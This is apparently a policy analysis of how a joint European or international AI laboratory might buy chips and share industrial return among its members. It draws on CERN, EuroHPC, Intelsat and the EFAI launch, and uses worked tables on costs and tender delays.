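### A few sellers with full order books

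An AI chip contains three expensive parts: the logic chip that does the calculations, stacks of fast memory next to it, and the packaging that connects them. Epoch AI estimated what these cost the four leading American designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. At the end of 2025, memory accounted for 63% of the total, packaging for 15% and logic for 13%. The memory estimate could be off by about ten percentage points either way.

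TSMC makes the logic chips and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026)). None of the four is based in a CERN member state. The finished chip also sells for much more than its parts cost. Bernstein calculated that Nvidia's gross profit alone is about 29% of total spending on an AI data centre, so a European factory that assembled the chips would capture only a small part of their price.

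Supply of all three parts is tight. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory. The four designers used nearly all the world's fast memory in the second half of 2025, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that capacity was short both on TSMC's most advanced production lines and in its packaging, and that Nvidia and Apple still took most of it.

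SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. The company has already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its planned 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. By August 2026, manufacturers had finished much of their negotiation over 2027, according to industry sources cited by Han (2026) in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*. The shortage also affects ordinary servers, because AI data centres are projected to take about 70% of this year's supply of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*.

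Sellers in this position can raise prices. TSMC may raise its packaging prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, though TSMC has not confirmed this. Customers who want advanced chips beyond their original TSMC allocation may also pay premiums, which could raise some costs by as much as 25%. TSMC aims to more than double its monthly packaging capacity in 2027, so the packaging bottleneck may ease sooner than the one in memory.

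CERN's preferences depend on firms wanting the order enough to compete for it, and alignment also depends on a bidder being able to afford a lower price. A server maker in Poland can cut its own margin, but it cannot make Nvidia or SK Hynix cut theirs. If AI chips make up two-thirds of its server's price, a 15% cut in the total price would take nearly half of the remaining third.

A long tender is also riskier when prices are rising. A firm that must hold its price for several months while it waits for a committee to meet will probably add a margin to cover the risk, or ask for a clause that ties the price to the cost of memory. CERN had to negotiate such price revision formulas in 2022, when raw materials and energy became much more expensive.

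### What imported chips do to a return coefficient

Suppose a joint laboratory spends 1,000 million francs on a data centre in roughly Bernstein's proportions, with 580 million going to servers and networking and 420 million to the building, power and cooling. One member, which pays 10% of the budget, assembles all the servers from imported parts. The other members, which pay 90%, supply everything else.

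| | Assembly counts as the last major transformation | Assembly does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases in the calculation | 1,000 million | 420 million |
| Coefficient of the assembling country | 58% / 10% = 5.8 | 0% / 10% = 0 |
| Average coefficient of the other members | 42% / 90% = 0.47 | 100% / 90% = 1.11 |

The same factory can thus give its country a coefficient above Switzerland's at CERN or no return at all, depending on how the laboratory classifies one step of production. Neither result describes the benefit well, because the assembling country earned something, but far less than 580 million francs. Most of that money went to chip designers and manufacturers abroad.

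The second column also doesn't show how much money left the membership. The other members paid 900 million francs and received 420 million, yet their average coefficient is above 1 because the calculation leaves out the 580 million spent on imports. CERN can accept this because much of what it buys comes from its own members. A laboratory that imported more than half of its equipment by value could report a perfect balance even though less than half the money came back to its members.

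CERN's 60% test of origin would raise the same question for limited tenders. AI chips are 39% of Bernstein's total and computing hardware is about 58%, so the chips make up about two-thirds of the hardware's value. If CERN assessed a server part by part, no country without an AI chip industry could reach 60%. If it treated the assembled server as one product, any eligible country with an assembly plant would pass easily.

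### How EuroHPC shares its machines

The EU and its partner countries have largely avoided this problem in their joint computer purchases by sharing out the use of the machines. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) combines money from the EU budget and participating states to set up supercomputers around Europe.

The EU has paid up to half the cost of its largest machines, and the host country and its partners have paid the rest. For example, the EU financed half of LUMI, in the Finnish town of Kajaani, and a group of about ten countries, including Switzerland, Poland and Estonia, financed the other half. The EU received half of the machine time, which it allocates to researchers across Europe, and the countries divided the other half roughly according to what each had paid. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company, won the contract for the computer and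 used AMD's chips.

In January 2026 the EU's governments extended EuroHPC's task to "AI gigafactories", sites large enough to train and run very large AI models. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU covers up to 17% of the construction cost of the computing infrastructure, and one or more participating states must contribute at least as much. A consortium, normally including private companies, pays the rest and all the running costs. A member state must commit its money before the call for proposals opens, so governments cannot bargain over contributions after learning who has won.

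The EU and each participating state receive machine time in proportion to what they contribute to the computing infrastructure. If a host country pays two-thirds of the states' part and two partner countries pay a sixth each, the host receives two-thirds of the states' machine time and each partner receives a sixth.

| Contributor | Payment (million euros) | Share of machine time | Share of votes on the site's public governance |
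|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 510 | 17% | 50% |
| Host country | 340 | 11.3% | 33.3% |
| First partner | 85 | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Second partner | 85 | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Consortium | 1,980 | The remaining 66% | None |

This example assumes that the EU holds half the votes, as it does in EuroHPC's other decisions on gigafactories, and that the states divide the other half in proportion to their payments. A decision needs 75% of all votes, so the EU and the host country can decide together (83.3%), but the EU and the two partners cannot (66.7%). A small contributor therefore gets its machine time but little influence, whereas each member has one vote in CERN's Council.

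Anyone based in an EU country, or in a country associated with the relevant EU programmes, may apply for the EU's own share of computing time, even if their government has not paid for the site. Access is free for public bodies and for the innovation work of small and growing companies. EuroHPC's governing board must step in if the division of this time becomes badly out of line with demand.

No country's firms are entitled to any of the contracts. If the consortium doesn't already include a technology supplier, it must choose its suppliers by fair, open and transparent criteria. It must also consider the security of the supply chain and the "Union added value", meaning the benefit to the EU as a whole. EuroHPC's general mission is to rely on a European supply chain as far as possible while still using the best components. This favours European suppliers over those from other regions, without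 favouring any one European country.

EuroHPC can restrict firms from outside the participating states for security reasons. In a note on the draft regulation, the Council of the European Union (2025) said that it had strengthened these safeguards. Countries can sign cooperation agreements that in principle exempt their firms, and the call for proposals may admit other firms that meet the security requirements. A gigafactory could hardly buy AI chips without such exceptions.

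The regulation also lets EuroHPC negotiate framework contracts that every gigafactory consortium may use to buy scarce parts such as advanced AI processors. This may be its most useful provision for buyers, because one agreement for several sites gives the seller a larger and more certain order, and a consortium that uses it can skip part of its own tender. Such contracts do not increase the supply of memory chips, however, and EuroHPC would still be competing with companies that sign for capacity years in advance.

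### How long EuroHPC takes

The European Commission planned to open the call for gigafactories in the first quarter of 2026, so the evidence on speed has to come from EuroHPC's supercomputers. The table shows four of the largest.

| Machine | Host country | Site chosen | Contract signed | Inaugurated | Months from site to contract | Months from contract to inauguration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
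| LUMI | Finland | June 2019 | October 2020 | June 2022 | 16 | 20 |
| Leonardo | Italy | June 2019 | October 2020 | November 2022 | 16 | 25 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | June 2019 | June 2022 | December 2023 | 36 | 18 |
| JUPITER | Germany | June 2022 | October 2023 | September 2025 | 16 | 23 |

EuroHPC opened the tender for JUPITER in January 2023 and signed the contract in October, about nine months later, which matches CERN's average for a full tender. The other seven months went on steps between the choice of site and the call for tenders. The last column slightly understates the wait, because a machine can be inaugurated before all of it is open to ordinary users.

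The whole process took at least three years for each machine. Sharing machine time seems to explain little of that, because the shares follow from the payments and need no negotiation during the tender. Construction, delivery and testing took the longest in three of the four cases. JUPITER's chips were new when EuroHPC signed the contract, but Nvidia was already selling a newer generation by the inauguration.

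MareNostrum 5 is the exception. EuroHPC cancelled the first tender in 2021 and signed a contract only a year later. Press reports linked the cancellation to a disagreement over whether to prefer a bid from the French company Atos, which promised more European technology, or one from IBM and Lenovo. Atos won the second tender. If those reports are right, a loosely defined preference for European suppliers contributed to a delay of about 20 months compared with LUMI and Leonardo. CERN's alignment rule has fixed conditions and could not cause a delay nearly that long. However, this is only one case, and the pandemic also disrupted EuroHPC's plans.

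### Repaying members in machine time or hosting

EuroHPC's approach is attractive for a joint AI laboratory because a country that pays 8% of the cost can receive 8% of the machine time. Its return is proportional wherever the chips were made, so the buyer can choose the cheapest or fastest offer. Machine time is also easy to divide, unlike a contract for electrical transformers, so it suits small contributors whose industry could not win a large order.

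Computing time is worth much less to a country that cannot use it. To use it, a government needs researchers and companies with suitable projects, staff to help them, and data to work on. Unused hours cannot be saved for later, and an hour on a five-year-old machine is worth much less than an hour on a new one. The gigafactory rules help a little by letting states pass some of their time to EuroHPC, mainly for small companies elsewhere in Europe, but a state gets no credit towards its contribution for doing so.

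Giving members machine time also leaves less for the laboratory's own work. EuroHPC's supercomputers serve thousands of separate projects, so dividing the hours among countries does little harm. A laboratory training one large model needs most of its machine at once. If it gave 30% of the time back to its members, it would need a machine 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43, times as large to keep the same capacity for itself. The members could instead share the trained model, which is almost free to copy, although running it for many users also takes machine time.

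Hosting the machines offers a more traditional return. The host country gets the construction work, maintenance jobs and experience of running the site, much as France and Switzerland do at CERN. EuroHPC spreads these benefits by placing machines in different countries. A joint laboratory could do the same with successive machines, or by training models in one country and running them in another.

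Only a few countries can host at once, however, and dividing a site has technical drawbacks. The EU allows a gigafactory to span several countries, but a single consortium must run all the sites as one system with very fast connections, and at least one site must be large enough to count as a gigafactory on its own. Countries also differ greatly in how much spare electricity they have, which may matter more than what they paid.

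Neither kind of compensation would satisfy a government that joined mainly to build up its industry. The countries that paid for LUMI received their share of the machine time, but the main contract went to an American company. They joined to get a supercomputer, and would probably have been less satisfied if they had promised their voters orders for their factories.

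## Setting a return rule for a joint AI laboratory

The existing plans for a joint AI laboratory contain little about orders for members' factories, which governments may want as well as machine time.

### What the plans say about buying

Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) drew up a European plan, *Building CERN for AI*, for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Their laboratory would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over its first three years, including about 25 billion for data centres. They say it won't succeed if it "gets tangled in traditional procurement", and they want its research leaders to hire, buy and award grants with little paperwork. Governments would sit on a board that deals only with strategy, with votes partly weighted by investment. If governments had much influence over research funding, they might favour projects that help their own industries.

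The plan doesn't specify who should receive the 25 billion euros of contracts, or what a member could demand if its firms received none. It offers members research on their own territory, through partner institutes and computing sites in several countries.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for a US-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would receive a share of the profits, votes, and the right to buy advanced chips. Half of the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The draft doesn't mention industrial return. It doesn't list chip purchases among the decisions that need a two-thirds majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could presumably decide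 by itself to buy them only from American firms.

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint AI laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the European Commission. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), private partners have committed 800 million euros over five years, and the states plan to provide 100 million hours a year on AI chips. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. A consortium of the states will own the laboratory, but Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the launch document doesn't specify how the states will divide the hours or which sites will supply them.

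Accounts of the launch mention no rule for sharing contracts either. EFAI can do without one for now, because its members contribute computing time on public machines. It will need one if it buys a large machine of its own. One of its founding partners is AMD, which sells AI chips, so EFAI would also have to decide whether a company that funds it may compete for its orders.

### How Intelsat's members reacted to a best-bid rule

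Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes its model from Intelsat, the organisation that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global satellite telephone system. Members were to receive contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their firms' price and quality were competitive. Votes followed expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%, Canada, Japan and Australia a combined 8.5%, and Europe about 31%. COMSAT, an American company, managed the system.

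The condition on price and quality mattered far more than the aim of distributing contracts proportionally. American firms had a long lead in satellites, and two of them, Hughes and TRW, were the prime contractors for the early series. European firms mostly worked as subcontractors.

European governments complained that they were paying for the growth of American industry. When the members renegotiated Intelsat's terms, in agreements that took effect in 1973, they capped the American vote at 40%, took the management away from COMSAT and made it easier for countries to set up separate systems. But they didn't ask for guaranteed contracts. The new agreement required Intelsat to hold open international tenders and choose the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. Governments that wanted a satellite industry paid for one outside Intelsat, as France and Germany did with their Symphonie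 satellites and as ESA's members did under *juste retour*.

It is hard to say how much of this was a reaction to the contracts. All sides had expected American influence to fall once other countries caught up, and Europeans also wanted more say over the system. Still, Intelsat bought from the best bidder and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, and the policy didn't drive members out. Its main drawback was probably that countries that won few contracts had a reason to support rival projects.

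### What nine months cost

A full CERN tender takes nine months on average, and approval of a large contract adds about three. That would be slow for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

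If a laboratory signs for a fixed amount of computing power m months late, its purchase shrinks relative to world sales by the factor

0.5^(m/9)

After nine months it is half as large. This overstates the loss if the laboratory has a fixed budget, since later chips usually give more computing power for the same money. The last column of the table is based on an improvement of 35% a year, but the real improvement could be smaller because memory chips are so scarce.

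| Delay in signing | Purchase relative to world sales, same computing power | Purchase relative to world sales, same money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 79% | 86% |
| 6 months | 63% | 73% |
| 9 months | 50% | 63% |
| 12 months | 40% | 54% |

These percentages matter most to a laboratory that wants to train models as large as the leading companies do. A laboratory that studies how existing models work needs a certain amount of computing power regardless of what others buy, and may even gain by waiting. EFAI plans to work on learning methods, simulation and models of the physical world, so it would probably lose less than a laboratory trying to build the largest model.

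A long tender doesn't always delay the laboratory's opening, because builders can work while buyers compare bids. But the laboratory then has to specify its chips a year or more before it signs the contract. It also joins the queue for them later, and manufacturers have already promised much of their 2027 and 2028 output.

Delays outside the tender matter as much as delays within it. The EU planned to open its call for AI gigafactories in the first quarter of 2026 but opened it on 30 July, about four months after the quarter ended (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). At Epoch AI's growth rate, quarterly sales of computing power rise by about a third in that time.

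### Which purchases should count

Suppose a laboratory spends 10 billion euros on purchases, in proportions close to industry estimates for AI data centres. It spends 6 billion on AI chips and the racks and fast links that their sellers supply, all from outside the member states. The other 4 billion goes on buildings, power, cooling, storage and similar items that members' firms can make.

If a joint AI laboratory spends 6 billion euros of a 10 billion euro budget outside its member states, no return rule can bring back more than 40 cents of each euro on average. A country that pays 20% of the budget contributes 2 billion euros, and its firms receive 800 million if the remaining 4 billion is spent in proportion to contributions.

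The laboratory could still count every purchase. Voters would then see where all the money went, and no official would have to decide what qualifies as a chip. But CERN's rule on origin might credit one country with the whole 6 billion for assembling servers. It would be fairer to subtract the price of imported chips. A rack that costs 3 million euros and contains 2.4 million euros of imported chips would then add 600,000 euros to the assembling country's return.

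Leaving chips out of the balance makes the coefficient fairer and lets buyers order them quickly. But it also gives buyers and sellers a reason to classify other purchases as chips. If a seller bundled 1 billion euros of cooling and network equipment into its chip order, only 3 billion would be left to balance. If the laboratory instead rented machine time from a commercial provider, the whole payment might count for the provider's country, even though most of it would pay for imported hardware.

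The laboratory should therefore publish the exempt share of its spending each year alongside the coefficients. If that share rose from 60% to 75% without a change in chip prices, the laboratory would be exempting purchases that the return rule should cover.

### An advantage or a guarantee

The laboratory's legal form may settle its return rule before its members discuss it. EU law bars public buyers from favouring firms from one EU country over those from another. CERN and ESA can do this because they write their own rules. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a joint undertaking, the EU legal form that EuroHPC uses, partly because an intergovernmental treaty would take too long, and they note that EuroHPC was operating ten months after it was proposed. But a joint undertaking probably couldn't copy CERN's alignment rule or ESA's guaranteed shares.

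If the members did choose a treaty, they could apply one of three rules to the 10 billion euros:

- **Guaranteed shares on everything.** The laboratory requires its suppliers, including chip sellers, to place work in each member country. Prices rise by 5% to 12%, the range that studies of reserved sales suggest. Chips go through a full tender and committee approval, and negotiations over where to place the work add six months.
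- **Alignment on everything.** Prices rise by 0.1% to 0.9%, from CERN's experience at the low end to the theoretical result for four bidders at the high end. Chips go through a full tender and committee approval.
- **Chips exempt, balancing on the rest.** The laboratory negotiates its chip order directly in three months. Of the remaining 4 billion, it limits 15% to countries with low returns, at prices 5% to 12% higher, and applies alignment to the rest.

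| Rule | Extra price (million euros) | Months to the chip contract | Chip purchase relative to world sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed shares on everything | 500–1,200 | 18 | 46% |
| Alignment on everything | 10–90 | 12 | 63% |
| Chips exempt, balancing on the rest | 33–103 | 3 | 100% |

The last column uses the fixed-money assumption from the table on delay and sets the fastest rule at 100%. All the prices and times are rough, and the 5% to 12% range is little more than a guess for AI chips. A seller with a full order book might refuse to move work to a member country.

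Applying the alignment rule to every purchase adds the least to the price. Its weakness is that the chips spend a year in tender, though the right to match adds very little to that time. The right to match also wouldn't do much for the chip purchases, because a server maker can't cut the price of the chips.

Exempting the chips could raise their price, because a seller that knows it has no rival can ask for more. The table doesn't include this risk. If direct negotiation raised the chip price by 3%, the laboratory would pay an extra 180 million euros, more than the total cost of balancing the other purchases. To limit this risk, it would need offers from at least two chip designers, even without a formal tender.

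The laboratory should also buy power and cooling equipment before it buys chips, so that a late tender doesn't leave chips idle. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at four years, so 6 billion euros of chips lose about 125 million euros in value each month. If a balanced tender for transformers finished one month late and the chips sat idle, that loss would exceed even the high estimate of the cost of balancing.

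A bidding advantage has failed if members' returns stay low for years and they cut their pledges when funding comes up for renewal. A guaranteed return is more likely to fail during construction, when contracts draw only one bid, prices are far above the buyers' estimates and deliveries are late.

### How long to wait before judging a balance

A short period reassures ministers, who want results while they are in office. But the laboratory would buy most of its buildings and power equipment in a few large contracts. Suppose it spent the 4 billion euros through 40 contracts of 100 million each. A country that pays 2% should receive 80 million, which is less than one contract. Its coefficient would be 0 if its firms won no contracts and 1.25 if they won one, and both figures would be poor measures of the laboratory's fairness.

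A longer period smooths out this luck, but it also lowers the return, because chips need replacing sooner than buildings and transformers. If the laboratory spent 6 billion on new chips after four years and only 1 billion on everything else, the balanced part of its total spending would fall from 40% to about 29% over the eight years. A country that had won nothing in the first round would then have a much smaller pool of contracts in which to catch up.

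A four-year period like CERN's is probably a reasonable compromise because it covers one generation of chips. The laboratory should count contracts when it signs them, as ESA does, since payments for a large building can run for years. If contracts with suppliers in low-return countries bunched in the last months of each period, it would mean buyers were choosing suppliers to correct the return figures rather than on merit.

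### Who approves the contracts

The chip order would be the largest decision the laboratory makes, so the governments that pay for it have good reason to want a vote. They might also notice conflicts of interest, such as a founding partner that sells the chips. But waiting for a quarterly meeting could delay the order by three months, and delegates might judge an offer partly by the nationality of the firm that made it.

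Intelsat limited such delays. Contracts initially needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so some European members had to agree. If the members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which Canada, Japan and Australia could supply together without European votes.

A joint laboratory could adopt a shorter version of the deadline. For chips, its committee could approve a maximum price and quantity in advance and let the director sign any offer within those limits. The members would keep control over the money, and sellers would not have to hold their prices until the next committee meeting.

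The laboratory could use its records to check whether the arrangement worked. Long gaps between choosing a supplier and signing the contract would mean that the committee was too slow, and a cluster of contracts just below the committee's threshold would mean that staff were avoiding the committee. If delegates often rejected the bidder that the laboratory's evaluators had ranked highest, nationality would be the likely reason.

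### What else can serve as return

When at most 40% of the money can come back as contracts, other kinds of return matter more than they do at CERN.

| Form of return | Case for it | Case against it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine time | Easy to divide in proportion to payments | The laboratory may need the whole machine itself | Members leave their hours unused |
| Sites | Building work and jobs that voters can see | Few countries can host, and split machines are harder to use | Sites go to places with scarce or expensive power |
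| Staff posts | People take their skills home | Quotas would narrow the choice of candidates | Posts stay empty, or leavers don't return to member countries |
| Research results | All members can use them at once | Non-members can use open results for free | Members demand exclusive access |

The plans differ on how many sites the laboratory should have. Petropoulos and colleagues would spread part of the computing and research over several countries and ask the hosts to pay more. The AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens want a single centre that brings people and machines together, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). A single centre would probably suit the research better, but only one country would get the building work, so the others would need more of some other benefit.

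Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* credits CERN with helping all its members through scientists who work there for a time and then go home. That might work less well for an AI laboratory, because large companies could hire many of the same researchers at much higher salaries. Nationality quotas would make recruitment even harder. It would be better to offer fixed-term posts to researchers on leave from institutes in member countries and track where they go afterwards.

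Open research results are the easiest return to share because they benefit everyone. Petropoulos and colleagues expect the laboratory to become less open as its models become more dangerous. It would first release its models openly, then license riskier ones to approved companies, and finally run the most dangerous ones itself for paying users. Members would then have to divide the revenue, and could end up arguing over it much as CERN's members argue over contracts. EFAI promises open science but hasn't yet set the licences for its results.

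Forethought's proposed right to buy advanced chips could be worth more than any of these during a shortage. It costs the laboratory little, but it works only if the countries that make the chips are members and agree to it.

The laboratory should report each kind of return separately, because a single score would invite the same disputes over weights as Hartley's wider measure for CERN.

### Large payers, reluctant states and chip producers

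A country that pays 2 billion euros and sees 1.2 billion leave the membership may feel cheated by the exemption. The chips would come from abroad under any rule, but the complaint would still be politically powerful. If the laboratory gave members 30% of its machine time, a country paying 20% would receive 6% of the hours, worth roughly 600 million on a 10 billion euro machine, before running costs. Adding 800 million in contracts, the country could show a return of 1.4 billion. This accounting is crude, since a contract's value is not the same as its benefit, but ministers already defend CERN subscriptions in similar terms.

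Some states may refuse to join without guaranteed work. A new laboratory would have to persuade each government to pay, as ESA does for its optional programmes. EFAI's seven founders joined without any announced guarantee, but this is weak evidence that guarantees are unnecessary, because the founders are offering time on public machines rather than cash for a new machine. Intelsat's European members also joined without a guarantee, after concluding that they couldn't build a rival system.

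If a guarantee were necessary, the members could limit it to the 4 billion euros of purchases that their own firms can supply. If it raised prices by 5% to 12%, it would cost 200 million to 480 million euros. The guarantee would pay for itself if it attracted one member that contributed 500 million euros and would otherwise have stayed out, as long as it didn't delay construction. A limited guarantee would therefore be a much better bargain than one that also covered the chips.

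The balance is very different if some members produce chips. Forethought wants countries with essential parts of the chip industry among the founders, including South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If chips were exempt from the preferences and left out of the coefficients, a chip-producing country could receive most of the 6 billion and still get advantages for its other firms. The laboratory can avoid this by exempting chips from the preferences but counting member-made chips in the coefficients. The chip producer would then be well balanced and lose its advantages in other tenders.

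The result would look less unfair if that country paid a larger share of the budget. If one member made all the chips and paid 20% of the budget, its coefficient would be at least 3.0, and the others would average at most 0.5. If it paid 52%, the share that Forethought proposes for the United States, its coefficient could be as low as 1.15 and the others could average 0.83. Asking chip-producing members to pay more would therefore improve the balance more than any preference in the tenders.

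A country that makes chips might prefer to contribute them instead of money. Forethought's draft treaty seems to allow this, since it lets members contribute products. The laboratory would get its chips without a tender and perhaps ahead of other customers, but it would have to accept whatever model the country offered, and the country would have an incentive to overvalue its chips. An independent valuer should set the credit at the price other large buyers paid in the same quarter.
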